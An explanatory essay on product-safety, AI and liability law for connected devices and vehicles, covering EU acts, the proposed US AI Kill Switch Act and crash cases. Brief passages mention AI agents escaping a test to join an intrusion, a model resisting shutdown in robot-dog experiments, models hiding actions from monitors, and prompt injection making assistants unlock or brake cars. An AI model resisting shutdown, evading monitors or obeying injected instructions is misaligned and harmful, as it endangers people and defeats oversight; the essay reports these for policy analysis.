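The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers almost any product that contains software and can connect to a device or network, including thermostats, robot vacuum cleaners and lift controllers. Most of its duties apply to manufacturers.

The first of these duties has applied since 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that somebody is exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. The duty covers products already in people's homes as well as new ones.

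The main duties start on 11 December 2027. From then on, a manufacturer may sell only products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws. It must supply security updates for as long as it expects people to use the product, normally at least five years. This addresses Schneier's complaint about refrigerators that nobody updates, though many refrigerators will outlast the support. The manufacturer's own cloud service counts as part of the product if the product needs it to work, so the act would cover a permission check like the one that exposed 7,000 vacuum cleaners.

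The act excludes certified aircraft, medical devices, military equipment and cars covered by EU vehicle-safety law. Most of these have their own cybersecurity rules. Most consumer drones have no aviation certificate, so the act appears to cover them. A product sold before 11 December 2027 has to meet only the reporting duty unless the manufacturer substantially modifies it.

Consumer products also come under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024. Makers have to consider cybersecurity and any learning functions when they judge whether a product is safe. The regulation matters most for new kinds of household robot that have no detailed rules of their own.

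### Why the AI Act treats lifts differently from cars

The EU's AI Act regulates only some of the AI systems in machines and imposes its strictest duties on those it classes as "high-risk". An annex to the Act divides regulated products into two lists, which determine how those duties apply.

Lifts are on the first list, Section A. If an AI system is a safety component of a lift and needs an independent assessment under lift law, its provider must meet the Act's requirements directly. These include managing risks, checking the quality of training data, keeping logs, allowing human oversight and protecting the system against attack. Few lifts have such a component today.

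The EU AI Act lists cars, aircraft and drones in Section B of Annex I, so its high-risk requirements do not apply to them directly. Instead, the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new rules under vehicle or aviation law. The AI Act can therefore impose fewer duties on the maker of a neural network that steers a car than on the maker of one that monitors a lift door, although car law adds many duties of its own.

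The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. The European Parliament had approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It took effect on 27 July, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*.

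*What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) explains that the technical standards companies needed were not finished. Systems that affect fundamental rights now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and AI inside regulated products has until 2 August 2028. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* lists lifts among the products with the later deadline.

Because the Act is not retroactive, the delay also permanently exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless somebody significantly changes them. In *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), the German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky said that companies now have a reason to sell their riskiest systems early. That incentive may be weaker for lifts, since manufacturers design them for decades of service and will want to keep improving the software. But a lift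 used for 25 years could keep its exempt AI for much of that time.

### What the postponement changed for machinery

The July law moved machinery from the list that includes lifts to Section B, alongside cars and aircraft. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* says the reason is that the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation might overlap. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer should no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

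The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It covers factory robots and forklifts but excludes most household electrical appliances. Manufacturers will have to protect safety-related controls against tampering and foreseeable malicious attacks.

The Commission has until August 2028 to transfer the AI Act's safeguards into machinery law. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that until it does, no equivalent AI-specific duties apply and workers lose protection. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI braking fails to recognise a person, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault.

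The gap is smaller for testing than for training data and record-keeping, because the Machinery Regulation already requires an independent body to assess safety components that use self-evolving machine learning. The direct AI Act duties would not have applied to forklifts before August 2028 either, so workers lose protection mainly if the Commission misses its deadline or weakens the requirements.

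### The AI Kill Switch Act

All these laws regulate products or the people who use them, whereas the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would regulate AI developers. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face intrusion. In a statement quoted by CFO Dive, Lieu listed "controlling transportation systems" among the things AI now does.

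The bill covers AI systems that would cost more than $100 million to develop at US cloud-computing prices. A company has duties under the bill if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar connection, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The definition also includes companies that operate a larger system that contains the AI, so it does not exclude carmakers. But the $500 million would have to come from the AI itself, and a lift company is very unlikely to earn that much from it. In practice, the bill would apply to large AI developers.

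Those developers would have to be able to stop their model, cut off individual users or shut it down entirely. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident". Any one of the following would count:

- The AI causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through behaviour that its developer or operator did not intend.
- The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
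- The AI hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- The AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by removing its own safety restrictions.

The last three do not require a death. If a large developer's model resisted being switched off in a customer's household robot, as in Palisade's experiments with a robot dog, that might be enough on its own.

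The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether an incident had occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and could then order the company to act. Anadolu Agency says the company would carry out the order itself, because the bill does not give the government a button connected to the company's servers. The order would have to be proportionate, so it might restrict one capability and leave the rest running. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and later go to court, but this request would not suspend the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

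Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, told Roll Call that no law currently guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models (*AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The government can restrict models in other ways. In June 2026, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it had to suspend access for everyone.

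Adam Thierer, the think-tank critic of the bill, told Reason it was very unlikely that the government could use such a power quickly enough against a cyber intrusion. He also fears that officials could abuse a switch that controls a technology people use to communicate, and notes that American law does not bind Chinese developers. He warns against overregulation by saying that drones deliver blood to villages in Africa but that this is illegal in the United States. This is overstated, since American companies already deliver by drone, beyond the pilot's sight, with FAA approval.

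His point about speed is strong for devices. If an AI agent sent a dangerous command to thousands of moving cars, most of the harm would occur within minutes, before three senior officials could confer. A shutdown order would be more useful against an agent that kept attacking for days, but it would not affect copies of a model that other people run on their own computers.

A shutdown could itself cause many devices to fail at once if they depended on the same model. The bill would partly address this by requiring those who write the detailed rules to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and whether to make companies switch dependent services to a backup or an earlier version.

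It is doubtful whether the bill would cover the event that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and that the Hugging Face intrusion began during a test. However, the bill defines red-teaming, one form of such testing, as work in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exemption ended when the agents escaped.

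The bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, he can reintroduce it from a stronger position. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and the party's House members have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post.

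### An assistant added after sale

Suppose that in March 2027 a small European company begins selling a voice assistant built on a large developer's language model. One version is installed in existing lifts. Residents can use it to call the lift, and it also answers emergency-button calls and passes on those it classifies as genuine. The other version is a phone app that unlocks a car's doors and sets its heating by sending commands through the carmaker's servers.

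| Rule | Assistant in an existing lift | Assistant app for a car |
|---|---|---|
| EU approval of the device | Covered the lift when new; the assistant is not on the list of safety components | Covers the car and the carmaker's handling of its servers, but not the app company |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting at once; main duties for units sold from 11 December 2027 | Probably the same, because the app is not part of the approved car |
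| General Product Safety Regulation | Probably not, if the buyer is a building owner | Yes, as a consumer product |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Possibly, but not before August 2028 | None directly |
| US rules, if sold there | The local lift code, if the work counts as an alteration | Recall law, if the app counts as vehicle equipment |
| AI Kill Switch Act, if passed | Only the model's developer | Only the model's developer |

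If the carmaker instead offered the same assistant through an over-the-air update, Regulations 155 and 156 would apply to the maker, and the Cyber Resilience Act probably would not.

American regulators can act against add-on driving products even though these do not need approval before sale. In 2016 the start-up Comma.ai planned to sell a kit that would give ordinary cars some self-driving ability. NHTSA demanded information about its safety and threatened fines, and the founder cancelled the product. He later published the software for anyone to use. A recall system built around companies can easily lose track of code released this way. The regulator would also be less likely to look into an assistant that only unlocks doors and sets the heating.

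In March 2027, no rule in the table would require an independent test of whether hidden instructions could make the assistant open a car. The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest, because it will ban known exploitable flaws from December 2027. But prompt injection is a well-known weakness of language models. If regulators treat it as a known flaw, they may have to keep most such assistants off the market. If they accept it as unavoidable, the ban will do little about it. A sensible compromise would be to judge assistants by what they can do when misled, and to require fixed limits on the commands they can send.

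The reporting duty has a similar weakness, because the 24-hour deadline starts when the company learns that a malicious person has exploited a flaw. The researchers who used a calendar invitation to open a window did so on their own devices, so an equivalent demonstration on this assistant would not trigger the deadline. Attacks on customers would, but the company might never notice them, because an unlocking command sent through a misled assistant looks like one from the owner.

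The AI Act is harder to apply to the lift version. Choosing which emergency calls to pass on looks like a safety function, but that makes the assistant high-risk only if lift law also requires an independent assessment. The lift had that assessment years before anyone added the assistant. Even if the assistant is high-risk, the company began selling it before August 2028 and so does not have to comply unless it significantly changes the design. The company might replace the underlying language model twice a year, and regulators have yet to settle whether a new model with the same hardware counts as a significant change.

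The lift's owner still has to keep the emergency alarm working. An inspector who presses the button on a quiet morning will probably get through, but will not learn how the AI assistant responds to a frightened caller who speaks another language. The owner can address this problem without a new law by requiring in the contract that every press of the button also reach a person, even when the language model is switched off.

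## Who is liable after an injury

An injured person who wants compensation has to show that someone is liable. They usually have to show that a manufacturer's product was defective or that a driver or owner was careless. In every claim, they also have to show that the defect or carelessness caused the injury.

### Why learned software complicates the questions

An engineer can show that a brake pipe is defective by comparing it with its design drawing. That test doesn't work for a neural network that brakes for a shadow, because no part is broken, every copy is identical, and the same parameters also produce thousands of correct decisions a day. The court has to decide how well the software should have driven, and Koopman argues that good average performance doesn't settle that question.

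Whether someone was careless depends on what they could have foreseen and prevented. Nobody at the developer chose the AI's mistake, and the people who collected the data, trained the model and installed it may work for three different companies. The claimant may have to show that one of these companies skipped a test that a careful company would have run.

To find the cause of an injury, engineers can replay the recorded sensor data through the same version of the software. Language models are harder to replay because they usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose an assistant requests braking in 3 out of 10 replays that include a suspicious message, but in only 1 out of 10,000 replays without it. Only about 1 in 3,000 of the braking requests that follow the message would have happened anyway, so the message is almost certainly the cause, even though the assistant doesn't request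 braking in most replays. But this test needs the original message and the exact version of the model, and the company may not have kept either.

### Software under the EU's Product Liability Directive

Since 1985, EU law has let people claim against the maker of a defective product without proving carelessness. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, the new Product Liability Directive, extends this to software. It applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones.

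A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) states that software counts as a product even if it runs on a distant server, and that an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. Warnings can't make an unsafe product safe, and manufacturers have to allow for foreseeable lapses in users' concentration.

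Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. They lose this defence if software under their control caused the defect, including through an update or the lack of a necessary security update. Manufacturers count as having control if they are able to send updates. If an update like the one that cut the power in Jeep Wranglers injured the driver of a car sold in the EU in 2027, the maker could not defend itself by arguing that the car was safe when it left the factory.

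A security flaw can also make a product defective, and the manufacturer's liability is not reduced because a hacker exploited the flaw. A product can likewise be defective if it becomes unsafe when it loses its internet connection, which could matter for robotaxis that stop in traffic, as Baidu's did in Wuhan.

Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and not for pure financial loss or breaches of privacy, so the owner of a hacked vacuum cleaner could not use it to claim for being spied on. Free software shared outside a business is exempt. The right to claim for most injuries ends ten years after the product went on the market or into service. A lift that enters service in January 2027 may run until 2050, but its passengers will lose this right in January 2037 unless somebody substantially modifies the lift. Ordinary updates don't restart the ten-year period.

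### When a court presumes a defect

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but most of the evidence is on the manufacturer's computers. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose what is relevant, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if any of the following applies:

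- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that exists to prevent this kind of damage.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- Technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely.

If the law requires a product to keep logs and the product can't, the court presumes a defect. A recall counts as evidence but does not create a presumption by itself. A person suing over an AI system doesn't have to explain how the system works to show that proof would be too difficult. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption.

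Member states had to turn the directive into national law by 9 December. In early November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia as having finished. It omits Germany, which published its act in the official gazette on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland had promised to meet the deadline but had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If a country is late, an injured person generally can't rely directly on the directive against a private company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

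The directive covers only products. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, was meant to fill gaps in the rules on harm from AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) explains that other claims still depend on national law.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

American product liability is mainly state law. Most states recognise manufacturing defects, where an item differs from its design, as well as dangerous designs and inadequate warnings. Claims about machine-learning software usually concern its design or warnings, since every copy matches the design. In many states, a claimant who challenges the design must show that a safer one was practical.

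On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through a junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h). It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

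In August 2025, a Miami jury valued the losses of Benavides's estate and Angulo at about $129 million and found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share was $19.5 million to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026), and faces dozens of similar cases.

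The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. The appeal was still pending in November, when Tesla argued in its brief that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side replies that the jury heard enough evidence that Autopilot's safety had been misrepresented to McGee and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

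Business groups have filed a brief supporting Tesla. It opposes a legal duty to fit cars with safety features that are not standard in the industry, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the verdict overturned or, failing that, the punitive award cut to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If that limit were based on Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensatory damages, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. The current $200 million punitive award would already be within the limit if it were based on the couple's whole $129 million loss.

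Under EU law, by contrast, a third party's fault does not reduce what a manufacturer owes, so Tesla would have been liable for the couple's entire loss and could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee. But European courts usually award much smaller sums for deaths and injuries, and the directive provides no punitive damages.

### California's AB 316

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section, added by a bill called AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026.

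Defendants can still argue that something else caused the injury or that nobody could have foreseen it. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the ban narrow but targeted. The ban probably changes little in claims over defective products, where the manufacturer's intentions don't matter. It could matter more in negligence claims, where a company might otherwise argue that its staff did nothing wrong and the model made its own decision.

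The word "used" means the law applies to drivers too. If a pedestrian sues a driver who was supervising a car's software, the driver can't use the defence that the software acted on its own. The driver can still offer evidence that the software failed without warning and that its maker shares the fault. No court appears to have applied the law in a published judgment yet.

### Britain's insurer-pays-first rule

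A person who can't work after a crash may not be able to wait years for a judgment against a carmaker. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 therefore makes the insurer pay first if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The injured person, who may have been in the driver's seat, doesn't have to prove a defect or carelessness. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the carmaker or anyone else at fault.

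The policy may exclude an insured person's own injuries if they happened because that person didn't install an update they knew, or should have known, was critical for safety. The insurer must still pay other victims, but can sometimes claim the money back from the person who skipped the update. The rule applies only to approved cars that need no human supervision, so it would not have covered McGee's crash. For a supervised car, the victim normally has to show that the driver was careless before the driver's insurer pays.

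Once the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is fully in force, the authorised company will answer to the regulator for how the car drives itself, and may face a fine or lose its authorisation. Prosecutors will not be able to charge the person in the driver's seat for the car's driving, but that person must respond if the car gives a proper signal to take over.

Great Britain's law on defective products still dates from 1987 and is based on the old EU directive. On 8 October 2026, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed treating software and AI as products. The Commission's final report is expected in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). Northern Ireland has to follow the new EU directive.

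### The Uber death in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. Police said she had been streaming a television programme on her phone. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it and was looking at work messages.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software kept reclassifying her and could not recognise a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking when Uber's software was driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to one.

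The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her less hard. It listed Uber's poor safety management and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

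### Do operators take the blame for the machine?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they had limited control over. Vasquez got a criminal record for failing at a task that people are known to do badly, while the company that designed the task was never charged. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's chief executive suggested that the pilots had not completely followed procedures.

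Manufacturers reply that a driver who agrees to supervise a car has to do so. In *Benavides*, their trade association argues that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An operator can also blame the machine unfairly. Investigators found that the driver whose Tesla hit a house in Texas had pressed the accelerator fully and overridden the software (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*).

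Neither Tempe nor Key Largo is a clear case of someone being blamed for a fault they could not prevent, because Vasquez and McGee could each have seen the danger by looking at the road. The Lion Air pilots are a better example, since they were fighting a program they had never been told about. In the two road cases, it is harder to decide how much a company owes for inattention it could have predicted. The Miami jury divided responsibility between the driver and Tesla, which seems fairer than putting it all on either one. A criminal court can't divide guilt by percentage, so whom prosecutors choose to charge matters more.

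### A hidden instruction on the motorway

Suppose somebody in Germany buys a new car in 2027 and lends it to a friend. The car's AI assistant reads messages aloud and can ask the driving software to stop the car if the driver feels ill. No carmaker is known to let an assistant request a stop today. An attacker sends a message containing a hidden instruction, the assistant requests a stop, and the car brakes hard at 110 km/h. A van hits it from behind. The friend injures her neck, which costs her €100,000 in lost earnings and medical bills. A month earlier, the carmaker had issued an update that makes the car ask the driver to confirm such a stop, but the owner had postponed installing it.

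Her claim against the carmaker is strong. She doesn't have to prove carelessness, and hard braking on a clear motorway looks like an obvious malfunction. The attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the claim. The carmaker could say that it had supplied an update. The directive protects manufacturers if the only defect is a missing update that the owner failed to install, but this car was already vulnerable when it was sold. The carmaker would also struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the weakness, since researchers had published the calendar attack on Gemini in 2025.

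The claim against the model developer is untested. The developer supplied a component, so she could claim the full €100,000 from it if the model was defective. The developer would probably reply that all current language models can follow hidden instructions, and that the defect was the carmaker's decision to connect one to the brakes. The directive exempts a component maker that can prove that the defect came from the design of the whole product. A court would have to decide whether a weakness that every competing model shares is still a defect.

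The attacker is clearly liable because the harm was deliberate, but the injured person may never find out who the attacker was, and the attacker may have no money.

Her claim against the owner is weak or at best untested. The owner isn't a manufacturer, so the directive does not apply. German law makes a car's keeper liable without fault to many of the people it injures, but not to the person driving it, so she would have to prove that postponing the update was careless. That would be easier if the notice had warned of sudden braking than if it had promised "improvements".

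The driver's own conduct could reduce her compensation, but she didn't postpone the update and had no time to stop the braking. If she had owned the car and a court had found her 20% responsible for skipping the update, she would have received €80,000. The van's driver might also claim against her, but the car's compulsory insurance would normally pay.

Evidence could decide the case. She would need the assistant's logs, because the crash recorder that EU law requires in new cars stores data such as speed and braking but not the message that the assistant read. If the carmaker refused a court order to disclose the logs, the court would presume a defect. A German court could also order the model developer to disclose evidence, even if she had sued only the carmaker, but it would not presume a defect if the developer refused.

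In California, she could claim that the car's design was defective, and AB 316 would stop the carmaker and the developer from blaming the AI's autonomy. They could still blame the attacker or the owner, and no court has settled how a jury should divide the loss in such a case. In Britain, the insurer would pay her first if the car was approved and driving itself. If she was driving and the assistant interrupted her, that rule would not apply and she would probably have to prove a defect under the 1987 law.
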